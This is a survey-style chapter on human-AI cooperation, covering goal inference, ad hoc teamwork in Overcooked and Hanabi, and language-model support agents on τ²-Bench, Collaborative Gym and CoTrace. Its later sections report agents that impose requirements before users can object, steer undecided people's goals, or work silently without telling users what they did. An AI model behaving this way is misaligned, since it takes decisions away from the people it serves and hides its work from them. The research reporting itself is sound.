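Tracking intentions saved effort but not time, as guiding the robot by hand was more than twice as fast. Yet participants rated hand guidance as less efficient than either tracking system, perhaps because they were doing so much of the work. They also felt safest guiding the robot, and one explained that it "wasn't moving on its own". The check was most useful when the robot had misread someone's intention. In trials with at least one such mistake, it cut the person's energy use from 20.5 to 9.3 joules. With only ten participants, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

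Work done before a change of mind may still be useful, so a robot shouldn't simply start again. In *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), the robot keeps several guesses about which of the person's past actions still matter. If no guess fits any known recipe, it infers that the goal has changed and looks for a recipe that fits the latest action and as many of the earlier ones as possible. For example, if someone making a smoothie puts yogurt in a glass instead of the blender, the robot infers that they are now making a parfait, which also uses the berries it has already fetched. In simulations with 870 pairs of recipes, this method found the new goal sooner than one that relied on recent actions alone. But the simulated people changed their minds at most once, the robot needed a complete list of recipes, and the cook in the only physical trial was one of the researchers.

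### People who are not sure what they want

All these methods infer a goal by assuming how it affects behaviour, but people are not reliably rational. If the person with the bricks just takes whichever one is nearest, and half of them are red, then two red bricks are no evidence of the goal. The robot puts the chance of a wall at 88% when it is really 50%, and the average penalty for acting is 5 rather than 1.2.

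A partial remedy is for the assistant to assume that the person will make some mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational the robot assumed the person to be, and it did best at an intermediate setting. If it assumes random behaviour, it learns nothing from the person's actions, and if it assumes perfect behaviour, it can't distinguish between goals that call for the same best action. A better remedy, used by Laidlaw and colleagues, is to base the assistant's model of the person on recordings of people. Eighteen sessions were enough in Minecraft, but for each kind of task a designer needs new recordings of the people who will use the assistant.

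Relying on teaching is also risky, because the best pair of rules works best only if both partners follow it, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the person. A robot that expects to be taught may see a signal where the person didn't intend one. If it expects a wall-builder always to choose red as a signal, it will treat one blue brick as proof of a tower. Half of the Minecraft recordings show how people actually behave when they have a helper, which offers some protection against this mistake.

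In an assistance game, the person also sees θ at the start, and θ never changes. Real people, however, may not know what they want. Most of the experiments avoid this problem by assigning the goal, such as a blueprint in Minecraft or a recipe for a simulated cook. θ could instead represent tastes, such as liking quick and healthy food, which a person can have before choosing a dish. The kitchen robot that accepts vague preferences partly takes this approach, although each simulated cook still had a particular recipe in mind.

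Replying is harder when people form their goal during the work. Someone who hasn't decided what to build may see the robot start on a wall and settle for a wall. The robot's guess then comes true partly because the robot acted on it, and every measure in these studies would count this as a success. A question can have the same effect, since "red or white sauce?" may stop a person from thinking of pesto. Methods that track changes of mind don't solve this problem. Huang and colleagues, for instance, assume the person chooses goals independently of what the robot does.

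A cautious assistant can begin with work useful for many goals. AssistanceZero can dig a foundation while knowing little about the house, and the robot that looks for critical decision points prefers actions that many recipes share. This gives the person longer to decide, but the shared work eventually runs out. Researchers could measure how much an assistant influences people's goals by letting people build whatever they like, with and without help, and comparing the houses.

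## A shared kitchen: cooperating with an unfamiliar partner

The Minecraft assistant didn't know what the person was building. Two cooks making onion soup both know the goal, but they can divide the work in many ways, and if they have never cooked together, neither knows which way the other is used to.

Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, call this problem ad hoc teamwork. They challenged researchers to build an agent that works well with teammates it has never met, on tasks they can all contribute to. Their example is a group of strangers in a park who see a cyclist fall and get badly hurt. Everyone wants to help, but nobody knows who has a phone or who has learned first aid, and they don't all speak the same language.

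They also propose a way to compare two candidates for such a team:

1. Pick a task, and a team that can already do it competently.
2. Remove one member at random.
3. Put each candidate in the empty place in turn and record the team's score.
4. Repeat with other tasks and teams, and add up the scores.

The candidate must work with its teammates as they are, because somebody else programmed them. Cooperation was easier for Tambe's helicopter pilots because they all ran the same rules.

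### Ten points or nothing

Suppose two cooks share a kitchen with a counter in the middle, and each can walk around it clockwise or anticlockwise. They score 10 if they go the same way and 0 if they collide (these numbers are invented).

| | Second cook goes clockwise | Second cook goes anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| First cook goes clockwise | 10 | 0 |
| First cook goes anticlockwise | 0 | 10 |

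One pair of cooks practises until both always go clockwise, and another until both always go anticlockwise. Each pair scores 10. If the pairs swap a member, both new pairs score 0. A cook who chose at random would score 5 on average with any of the four. Both original pairs met the specification "score as much as possible", and no amount of further practice together would have revealed that their members could not work with cooks from the other pair.

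Real programs can also struggle with unfamiliar partners. In the card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and can give only a few limited hints. The highest score is 25. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) lists one learning agent that averages 24.0 with a copy of itself and 3.0 with agents from separate runs of the same training. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) found that mixed teams of learning agents scored barely above zero. Some Hanabi agents had learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card is playable, a convention that an unfamiliar partner has no way of knowing.

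Training a program against copies of itself, known as self-play, had worked extremely well in competitive games such as Go. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* why it carries over badly to cooperation. If a program plans for a perfect opponent, the opponent's mistakes can only help it. In their small example, it expects 3 points and gets 7. But a program that plans for a perfect partner can be hurt by the partner's mistakes. It picks the branch that could yield 8 points, the partner makes the wrong move, and they get 1, the worst possible result.

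### Overcooked as a formal task

To study this, Carroll and colleagues built a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks serve as many soups as they can in a limited time. Formally it is a multi-agent Markov decision process, which is the general model for partners who share a reward but without private observations, because both cooks see the whole kitchen. In Overcooked:

- The state records where the cooks are, what they are holding, and what is in the pots and on the counters.
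- Each cook has six actions: up, down, left, right, stay still, and "interact", which picks up, puts down or serves something depending on what the cook is facing.
- Both cooks get a reward of 20 points whenever either serves a soup.

A soup needs three onions in a pot and 20 time steps to cook. Someone then has to put it in a dish and carry it to the serving counter.

The game has five standard kitchens. In the Coordination Ring, as in the example above, the cooks block each other unless they go round the same way. In Forced Coordination, a wall separates the cooks, and one has to pass onions and dishes to the other. The Counter Circuit is a long loop in which a cook can make soup alone, but a pair does better by passing onions across the middle.

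### Practising with a model of people

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They used half of the recordings to train a network to predict what a person would do in each situation, and then trained an agent to cook with this imitation of a person. They trained a second imitation on the other half and used it as a test partner. For comparison, they also tested agents that had trained only with copies of themselves or with a small population of other agents. These agents did very well with agents trained the same way, but much worse with the test partner.

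Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than either of the others. It did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. In some kitchens it also outscored pairs of people.

The differences were smaller than in simulation, probably because the people adapted. In the Coordination Ring, self-play agents acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one, and waited there for a soup while the person filled the other. The agent trained with the human model used both pots and often let the person choose the route.

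Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation, that the imitation person prepared its partner for more situations simply because it was more erratic than a trained agent, whether or not it resembled a human. They thought this unlikely, but suggested a relevant experiment, training one agent in many kitchens to see whether self-play then worked better. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared imitation models like this one with the original recordings, by the share of onions and deliveries each player handled, and found that the models covered only part of the range of human play.

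### Practising with varied partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained a cooking agent without using recordings of people. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages. In the first, they trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that the agents would settle on different conventions. They kept three versions of each agent, from the start of training, the point where it reached half its final score, and the end. This gave them 96 partners ranging from useless to expert. In the second stage, they trained a new agent to cook with all of them. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

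The weaker partners were essential. When the agent played with an imitation person, the pair delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 if the agent had practised with experts alone. With a partner that acted at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Increasing the number of separately trained partners from 4 to 32 raised the score with the imitation person from 8.4 to 10.6, but increasing it to 128 made little further difference.

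In a study with 114 people, the new agent scored higher than agents trained with copies of themselves, with a population of other learning agents, or with a human model. This weakens the case that an agent needs human data to work with people. However, the human model was built from only half of five recorded games per kitchen, so an agent trained with a better model might have scored higher.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) varied the partners more deliberately, by training agents on a set of conventions chosen to differ from each other. In the Coordination Ring, its agent was the only one tested that outscored an expert human partner, and it did so narrowly. The convention an ordinary self-play agent would learn suited 50% of the situations in which conventions mattered.

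### Practising in many kitchens

All these agents had practised in the kitchens where they were tested. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha, Carvalho and colleagues ran the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had suggested. Their agent practised only with itself, but in constantly changing kitchens drawn from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ of them.

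They explain the idea with a smaller game, in which two players must each reach a different green square. If the squares are always in the same place, the players can learn "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner who learned the reverse. If the squares move every time, no such habit works for long. The agent trained with moving squares scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a layout it had never seen, close to a perfect partner's 0.955.

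The team then tested their cooking agent with 80 people in two of the standard kitchens, neither of which it had practised in. It scored significantly higher than a fictitious co-play agent that had practised in the same kitchen. It scored lower than E3T, an agent that had also practised there, with a partly random partner, while learning to predict what the partner would do. But E3T and fictitious co-play had each learned only one kitchen, and both scored zero when paired with unfamiliar agents in 100 new kitchens.

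Varying both the kitchens and the partners didn't work at first. When Jha and colleagues combined their method with E3T, the average score in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. The learning problem had probably become too hard for the network and training time they used.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, successfully combined varied partners with varied kitchens. They trained a set of partners across many kitchens, kept early, middle and late versions of each, and then trained a new agent with all of these versions, again across many kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game at every step, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner. Removing this prediction task clearly lowered the scores.

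In their version of the matching game, both players must go to the same one of two goals. When both the partner and the goal positions were unfamiliar, the agent from Jha and colleagues' method scored about half as much as the new agent. So changing the surroundings does not entirely stop agents from forming private conventions. In a study with 73 people in two kitchens, the new agent scored significantly higher than all five alternatives, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. This is the best result so far with agents that had never seen the kitchen, but the five alternatives did not include E3T, which had outscored Jha and colleagues' agent.

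### Working out who the partner is

Stone and colleagues compare a good ad hoc teammate to someone with a toolbox, who has a tool for each class of partner and a way to tell which class the current partner belongs to. The building assistant used Bayes' rule to infer a goal, and a teammate can use the same rule to infer a partner's class.

Suppose the robot in the ring-shaped kitchen considers three equally likely types. One goes clockwise 90% of the time, another goes anticlockwise 90% of the time, and a beginner goes either way at random. After one clockwise move,

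P(clockwise type) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.5) = 60%

and after three in a row it is 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.001 + 0.125) ≈ 85%. The beginner accounts for almost all of the rest. The robot can now go clockwise with some confidence.

Now suppose the partner is an expert who always steps out of the robot's way, and so goes clockwise, anticlockwise, clockwise and anticlockwise. The probability of this sequence is 0.0081 for each of the first two types and 0.0625 for a beginner. The robot therefore gives a 79% probability to its partner being a beginner after four moves, and 97% after eight if the pattern continues. Because the probabilities of the types have to add up to 1, when a partner fits none of them, the robot becomes increasingly sure of the one that fits least badly. It might then start doing all the difficult work itself, even though its partner is an expert.

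The agent built by Zhang and colleagues has no list of types. Instead, its network keeps a running summary of the game. The researchers paired the agent with early, middle and late versions of other agents, and found that a simple classifier could use the summary to identify the partner's version with better-than-chance accuracy, which improved as the game went on. When they applied the same classifier to games with people, those it labelled "late" reported the most experience of Overcooked on average, though the labels matched experience only loosely.

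The agent also adapts to its partner's skill. In one situation, it is holding an onion, the nearest pot contains one onion, and another pot contains two. With a skilled partner, it usually uses the nearest pot and relies on the partner to bring the third onion, but with a weak partner it tends to take its onion to the other pot so that at least one soup starts cooking. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the summary captures broad skill rather than what a particular partner intends, so it might not help much with the expert who keeps stepping aside.

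### When the partner is adapting too

Stone and colleagues note that if a teammate follows a fixed rule, the agent can learn the rule and choose the best response. An adaptive teammate makes even simple games hard to analyse. In the two-by-two game, suppose the cooks have just collided and each decides to go the way the other went. They will collide again, and will keep colliding for as long as both follow this rule.

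Let q be the probability that the person changes direction after a collision. If the robot keeps its direction, they match with probability q, and if it changes, they match with probability 1 − q. The robot should keep its direction if q is above one half and change if q is below. A robot that has practised only with stubborn partners will learn to change every time, which is the wrong choice with a considerate person. If the robot does not know q, it can toss a coin, which gives an even chance of matching each time whatever the person does.

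Carroll and colleagues trained an agent with a human model that didn't adapt during a game, so the agent could not learn to make use of people's ability to adapt. By contrast, Jha and colleagues suggest that their agent sometimes scores lower because it goes along with people who are using a poor strategy.

An autonomous system that knows more than its partner can also teach it, if the partner adapts to what it observes. Stone and colleagues describe a game with three slot machines, in which a teacher knows what each one pays on average. A learner can use only the two worse machines and always picks the one that has paid best so far. The teacher earns most right away by playing the best machine, but may do better overall by playing one of the others so that the learner sees what it pays. In an assistance game, the person has this reason to teach the robot, whereas here the autonomous system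 has it, and the learner doesn't know that it is on a team.

### The partner people prefer

In the Hanabi study by Siu and colleagues, 29 people played with two partners without knowing which was which. One followed rules written by a programmer, and the other was a learning agent designed to work with strangers. The scores didn't differ significantly, but people preferred the rule-based partner on nearly every measure, including trust and teamwork. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, they disliked the learning agent even when the team scored well.

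*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña et al., 2025) repeated the exercise with 241 people and eight kinds of agent rather than two, and again found that the final score only weakly predicted which partner people liked. Better predictors included how varied an agent's actions were, how well it played with other programs, and how often it made plainly good or bad moves, such as discarding a known playable card.

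Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found a case where people disliked the partner that gave the team its best score. In their game, a person and an agent each chase moving targets, and their points count towards a team score. One of the five agents, Ignorant, ignored what the person was doing and often took targets that the person was already chasing. When targets were scarce, teams with Ignorant scored highest, but people chose it in only 20% of comparisons with another agent. Neither the person's own score nor the agent's had a noticeable effect on people's choices. People preferred agents whose scores were close to their own, and minded a gap less when they were ahead.

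An agent could be a better partner without lowering the team's score much. Omit was one of four agents designed to take the person into account. When targets were scarce, its teams scored second, close behind Ignorant's, and people chose Omit 65% of the time. When targets were plentiful, its teams scored at least as well as Ignorant's.

Studies using Overcooked found similar results. In Strouse and colleagues' study, people preferred the agent trained with a human model to the one trained in a population, although the scores did not differ significantly. Jha and colleagues' agent was rated higher than E3T despite scoring lower, and a version with extra practice in the test kitchen was rated significantly higher. It also collided with people less often than any other agent. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports that people working with an AI partner increasingly delivered the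 dishes and left the onions to the AI, with no visible change in the team's score.

### What a reward for soup leaves out

The reward in Overcooked specifies what the pair should achieve, and it counts only soups. If the pair delivers the same number of soups, the reward is the same whether both partners adapt or a stubborn robot makes the person do all the adapting. A designer who wants a considerate robot therefore has to add consideration for the person to the specification.

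One way is to add a penalty for collisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent and its partner serve 10 soups and collide 15 times, while another agent and its partner serve 9 soups and collide 3 times. The first pair earns 200 points and the second 180. With a penalty of 2 points per collision, the totals become 170 and 174, which puts the second pair ahead. The ranking changes at a penalty of about 1.7, so someone has to decide how heavily to weigh collisions against soups. Asking people which of the two agents they would rather work with is a reasonable way to decide. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which tested agents with 40 people, reports collisions per delivery alongside the score, giving designers some of the data they need.

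Another way is to keep the reward and add a rule, such as

G (blocking ⇒ F[0,2] clear)

Whenever the robot blocks the person's way, it must move aside within two time steps. This rule doesn't require specifying how many soups would offset a collision, but the robot can obey it only if the person never traps it in a corner.

A rule for sharing the work is harder to write. Mayer and colleagues' results suggest that a player in a game wants to contribute about half, but someone who buys a kitchen robot may be happy for it to do all the washing-up. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* offers questionnaires, developed with data from 409 people, that measure how cooperative a partner seems. These can show that something is wrong, but the designer still has to work out which behaviour to change.

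### From onion soup to real work

Overcooked is simpler than a real kitchen, partly because the goal is fixed and both cooks know it. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known reward and doesn't infer what people want. Adding even a few ways to succeed can make an agent perform worse with new partners. When Jha and colleagues changed their small game so that players could meet the goal on either green or pink squares, their agent's score with new partners fell from 0.931 to 0.404, although it still beat the alternatives.

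Both cooks can also see the whole kitchen. When Jha and colleagues let players see only the squares next to them, their agent scored 0.74. The evidence from Hanabi, a game built around hidden cards, is more worrying. Siu and colleagues list one agent that averaged 24.0 with copies of itself, 21.1 with separately trained agents and only 9.2 with people. For the learning agent in their own experiment, earlier work had reported 24.1, 22.5 and 15.8 in the same three pairings. The test conditions varied, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but doing well with unfamiliar programs doesn't guarantee doing well with people.

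Players in these experiments have only six actions, which limits how unfamiliar a partner can be. A real cook can also hand over a knife by the blade, leave a pan handle sticking out, or taste the soup and decide it needs something else. But real work is easier in one respect, because cooks can talk to each other and the players can't. A cook can settle the two-by-two game by saying "I'll go left".

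A good score may also come from skill at cooking rather than cooperating. In the Counter Circuit, one of the two kitchens where both Jha and Zhang tested their agents with people, a fast agent can make soup by itself. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) avoids this problem by testing teams of two and three in kitchens where working alone doesn't score well.

The agent mostly played with strangers, for about a minute at a time. A household robot would have months to learn one family's habits, which should help, but it would have to avoid injuring anyone from the first day, for example by spilling hot soup on them. In Overcooked, a collision wastes only a moment, so an agent can safely learn which way its partner goes by bumping into them.

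## A support call: language-model agents that share control with a user

The cooks in Overcooked can't talk to each other, but a person and a language-model agent work together mainly by talking. The agent reads and writes ordinary language and can call tools, such as a command that changes a customer's phone plan. Suppose a customer on holiday contacts support because their mobile data has stopped working. The agent can switch on roaming for the account, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode on the phone. To solve the problem, the agent has to get the customer to check the phone's settings and change them.

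### Two sets of controls

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is a test built around this situation. In an earlier benchmark, τ-bench, the customer could only talk and the agent made every change. In the new telecom test, a second language model plays the customer. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records, and the customer has 30 for a simulated phone.

They describe the task as a DEC-POMDP, the model for partners who share a reward but see different things. They fill in its main parts as follows:

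- The state consists of the company's records, the phone's settings, and a log of everything the two have said and done.
- An action is a call to one of the partner's own tools or a message to the other partner.
- An observation is the result of a partner's own tool call or a message from the other.
- The reward, between 0 and 1, depends on the state.
- The instructions give the customer a scenario and the agent a company policy.

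Only one partner acts at a time. The agent can't see whether airplane mode is on, so it has to ask the customer to check. Actions on one side can also affect the other. For example, the phone can't roam until the agent enables roaming on the account.

The formal model specifies what the agent and the customer can each see and do. Two language models then simulate the call, and nobody computes the best pair of rules for them to follow. Only the agent is being tested. The simulated customer follows a script and uses the phone when asked, but does not try to work out the solution. In practice, the customer is therefore part of the agent's environment, even though the formal model describes them as a partner with a shared reward.

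### Faults that a program can check

The telecom tasks combine small faults, each defined by three kinds of function. For airplane mode, they are

- initialisation: set airplane mode to on,
- solution: the customer switches airplane mode off, and
- assertion: the phone's service status is "connected".

Barres and colleagues sorted the faults into 15 groups, with mutually exclusive faults in the same group. A program builds a task by taking at most one fault from each group. It then confirms that the solution steps make every assertion true and that the problem remains until every step is done. This produced 2,285 tasks, of which the team used 114. The tasks need between one and twelve actions.

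The benchmark scores a telecom conversation by running the assertions on the final state. Like other goal-based specifications, this one can be checked without a theory of what anybody believed, but it ignores how the agent reached that state. An agent that makes the customer restart the phone five times for no reason passes if mobile data works at the end. The benchmark can also check statements about the conversation itself, such as whether the agent identified the cause, but the telecom tasks don't use this option.

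### Guiding a customer instead of acting alone

In 2025, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks, compared with 74% of the retail tasks and 56% of the airline tasks from the earlier benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49% of the telecom tasks, and o4-mini solved 42%.

The team measured how much of the difficulty came from the customer by testing the agent alone, with a written summary of the problem and control of both the phone and the account. Bringing the customer back lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini.

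In a third version, the customer was present but the agent had the complete list of correct steps for both sides. Both models did better than in the ordinary test, and o4-mini improved more, so working out the steps was also part of the difficulty. On tasks with more than seven actions, success was close to zero in the ordinary test. Removing the customer helped somewhat on these long tasks, but less than on short ones, which suggests that length itself was a problem.

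The team gave some customers a persona. One was a 41-year-old office administrator comfortable with phones, and another was a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing and gets flustered. As expected, agents tended to do better with the administrator. Surprisingly, they did no better with customers who had no persona than with the librarian, and sometimes did worse.

### The gap on this test has closed

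OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 98.0% of the telecom tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 92.8%, with the original prompts and GPT-4.1 as the customer. An agent that controlled everything could score at most 2 points higher than GPT-5.5, so the gap for this model cannot be as large as the earlier one. Other models have done as well. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, lists a top score of 99.1% on its *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* leaderboard. In June 2026, it replaced the telecom test in its overall index with a banking test that better separates the leading models (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

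Scores this high are slightly puzzling because the simulated customer also makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues read 50 telecom conversations and found three in which a customer error made the task impossible. At that 6% rate, no agent could average more than about 94%. But with only 50 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%, and a better agent may also give the customer fewer chances to make mistakes.

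The banking test is part of *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026 by Sierra, the customer-service agent company behind the earlier tests. Agents must find the right procedure among 698 internal documents. GPT-5.2, the best model at release, completed about 25% of the tasks, and only 40% when given the documents it needed. The test mainly measures how well agents find and apply rules, so the low scores don't show that guiding a customer is still difficult.

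A second addition is more relevant because it replaces typing with a live phone call. Simulated callers have accents, sit in noisy cafés, interrupt, and grow impatient. At release, voice agents completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clean audio and no interruptions, but only 26% to 38% under realistic conditions. Text agents completed about 85% when they could reason before replying and 54% without that step. Many calls failed at the start because the agent misheard a name or email address and couldn't confirm who was calling. The typed test therefore left out much of what makes a support call hard, although these figures are for the voice systems of early 2026.

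### Working without taking turns

Support calls alternate between the two sides, but colleagues who share a document don't wait for each other to finish. Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Gym*, let the person and the agent act at any time. Each can use the task's tools, send any number of messages, or wait. Because a program doesn't notice changes by itself, the system sends notifications:

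- A change to the shared workspace notifies both partners.
- A change to something private, such as one partner's search window, notifies only that partner.
- A message notifies whoever receives it.
- A long period without activity notifies both.

The three tasks are planning a trip, writing the section of a research paper that discusses related work, and analysing a table of data. Shao and colleagues measure the outcome by whether the pair delivers a result within a step limit, and by the quality of the delivered results on a scale from 0 to 1. For the process, they ask people how satisfied they were, and measure how evenly the partners shared the initiative. A language model marks each message that directs the work or establishes a shared belief. If partner i sent a fraction pᵢ of the marked messages, then for two partners the score is

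H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂)

or 0 if one of them sent none. An even split gives 1, and a split of 80% to 20% gives 0.72. The formula is symmetrical, so it doesn't show which partner was in charge.

The team used simulated people to compare agents that worked alone with agents that could also communicate. The table shows results for two of the four language models they tested. The collaborative agent in the table is the version that first decides whether to act, speak or wait. The last column is delivery multiplied by quality, so an undelivered result counts as zero.

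| Task and model | Agent | Delivered | Quality if delivered | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel, GPT-4o | Alone | 87.3% | 0.591 | 0.52 |
| | Collaborative | 73.5% | 0.667 | 0.49 |
| Travel, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Alone | 99.0% | 0.577 | 0.57 |
| | Collaborative | 94.1% | 0.682 | 0.64 |
| Related work, GPT-4o | Alone | 96.0% | 0.583 | 0.56 |
| | Collaborative | 97.0% | 0.658 | 0.64 |
| Related work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Alone | 97.0% | 0.617 | 0.60 |
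| | Collaborative | 90.0% | 0.736 | 0.66 |
| Data analysis, GPT-4o | Alone | 99.1% | 0.408 | 0.40 |
| | Collaborative | 89.1% | 0.434 | 0.39 |
| Data analysis, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Alone | 100% | 0.358 | 0.36 |
| | Collaborative | 94.6% | 0.365 | 0.35 |

Quality was higher with collaboration in all six comparisons, but the product was higher in only three. Pairs that failed to deliver may have had the harder cases, and leaving those out would inflate the quality score.

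Collaboration looked better with real people. In 150 sessions, 99 participants worked with the GPT-4o agent, and every pair delivered a result because the participants made sure of it. Participants preferred the joint result to what an agent had produced alone in 86% of the travel sessions, 74% of the data analyses and 66% of the related-work sections. The collaborative agent could learn what the person wanted, while the agent working alone had only the initial request. People may also favour a result they helped to make, so ratings from outsiders would have been useful.

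Satisfaction with the process varied more. It was 4.06 out of 5 for data analysis, where the agent did most of the work and users mainly asked new questions. It was 3.06 for related work, where users knew the field, had firm views on how to organise it, and often had to give step-by-step instructions.

The team also reviewed 150 sessions with real people and 150 with simulated ones for failures. Communication failed in 65% of the real sessions, for example when agents worked without saying what they were doing or finished without telling anyone. Partners with a joint persistent goal would have had to report that they were done, but nothing in these agents' design required it. In 40% of the real sessions, the agent lost track of the situation and, for instance, asked again about something the person had already settled.

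Twenty professionals per task also tried the system with and without enforced turns. They rated their satisfaction with data analysis at 4.25 without enforced turns and 3.55 with them, and with travel planning at 3.95 and 3.55. In each task, 14 of the 20 preferred working without enforced turns. That split could easily be chance, but satisfaction was also higher without enforced turns in both tasks. The agents ran on models from 2024, so their failure rates are probably out of date. The difference between working with and without enforced turns is more likely to hold, because the agent was the same in both conditions.

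### Who made the small decisions?

An assistant can influence what a person wants. For example, someone who is undecided may settle for the wall that a robot has begun. None of the building experiments measured this influence. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) measures it in written conversations, where some of it is visible in the text.

They represent a goal as a desired outcome plus a set of requirements, each small enough to check. For a day in New York, the outcome is an itinerary, and one requirement might be a rest stop after lunch. Their software, CoTrace, uses language models to

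1. find the outcomes in a conversation and split each message into single actions, labelling each as shaping the goal, carrying it out, or neither;
2. list the requirements and record when somebody creates, revises or deletes one;
3. judge whether each action led to a requirement directly, indirectly or not at all; and
4. add up the influence of each partner in each role.

For speaker p, role ρ and requirement r, the last step computes

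M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r)

where the sum covers all actions a that p took in that role, and I is the influence of the action on the requirement. The indirect links matter because a person often thinks of a requirement only after seeing a draft.

Kim and colleagues applied this to 638 real conversations with four commercial chat services, covering programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The AI did 11% to 26% of the goal-setting, depending on the task, and nearly all of the execution. It contributed a larger share of the detailed requirements than of the overall aims. As conversations about data analysis went on, the AI began to introduce more requirements than the user.

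The design of the interaction strongly affects these shares. In simulations, an agent that had to send a message before each tool call introduced 42.9% of the requirements, compared with 24.5% for one that could act silently. When the simulated user was deliberately vague, the AI's share rose from 31% to 70%. A low AI share does not prove that the user decided everything, because a silent agent may make many choices that never appear in the conversation as requirements.

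More goal-setting by the AI didn't lead to better work. Across the simulations, the number of requirements had practically no correlation with the quality of the result. The finished work met 75.1% of the AI's own requirements and 62.7% of the user's, but the AI had carried out 35.3% of its requirements in the same turn that it introduced them. Without those, the figure is

(75.1 − 35.3) / (100 − 35.3) ≈ 61.5%

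which is about the same as for the user's requirements. The 35.3% is interesting for another reason, since the user had no chance to object to those requirements before the AI acted on them.

Ten people then planned a trip with a language model, rated each side's contribution from 1 to 5, and rated it again after seeing CoTrace's analysis. On average, they lowered the rating of their own part in carrying out the work by 1.8 points. They raised the rating of their own part in setting goals by 0.2 and lowered the AI's by 0.4. These last two averages are small because larger changes in both directions partly cancelled out. Nine of the ten noticed something about the collaboration that they had missed, and one said of the plan, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

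This study can't establish how badly people misjudge their contributions. It had ten participants, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people may have moved their ratings towards the numbers on the screen. Showing some participants altered numbers would help separate this effect from real insight. The larger analysis is stronger evidence, though it relies on language models as judges, whose labels were over 90% accurate in manual checks on a sample of conversations.

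### Agreements made in conversation

Language lets partners settle things as they work that the earlier models had to fix in advance. In an assistance game, the goal θ never changes, and the robot has to infer it from what the person does with bricks or ingredients. A customer can say what they want, hear what it would involve, and ask for something else. Either side can propose a division of the work, whereas the cooks in Overcooked could work one out only by colliding with each other.

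The specification now changes during the task, which makes it harder to check. Suppose the customer tells the agent, "Get me online until Sunday, but don't let roaming go over €10", and the agent agrees. A check that the phone is connected would pass even if the agent ignored both conditions. Collaborative Gym's formal model allows for instructions that emerge during the work, but none of its measures checks whether the agent followed each one.

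Both conditions are easy to write in temporal logic:

- G (roaming_charges ≤ 10)
- G (after_Sunday ⇒ ¬roaming_on)

A program could check them against the company's records, much as the telecom benchmark runs its assertions, but it would have to keep checking after the conversation ended. Translating the sentence into a formula is harder. For example, "until Sunday" may or may not include Sunday. The translation took weeks for the dressing robot, but a support call lasts a few minutes, so a language model would have to do it.

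CoTrace shows that a model can extract requirements from a conversation and keep a history of changes to them. But it extracts them after the conversation, and neither partner has agreed to the list. Even a model that gets each requirement right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten requirements on a list right only 35% of the time. A sensible design would have the agent read the conditions back in plain language and start work once the customer confirms them. Both partners would then have good reason to believe they had agreed to the same thing, which a chat log doesn't give them.

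The record would also need rules for changing it. If the cheapest roaming package turns out to be €12, the agent should tell the customer rather than delete the €10 limit itself. The customer may want to withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Some requests, such as "be quick about it", would have to stay outside the record or be expressed as an agreed number.

### Customers played by language models

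Most of these results depend on simulated users, mainly because they are cheap. In the original telecom experiments, simulating the customer's side of a conversation cost about 6 cents on average. Researchers can repeat the same call, change one thing about the caller, or run enough calls to train an agent, none of which is practical with people. Mistakes such as cancelling the wrong flight also don't harm a real customer.

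A simulated user first has to follow its script. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made errors in 40% of retail conversations and 47% of airline ones, but only 16% of telecom ones. They attribute the lower telecom rate to the simulated phone, since a customer who has to read the settings from a tool is less likely to invent them. *UserProxyBench* (2026) tests this reliability separately from realism. If the simulated user gives information away, makes up facts or stops early, the agent is no longer doing the intended task, even if the agent's score stays the same.

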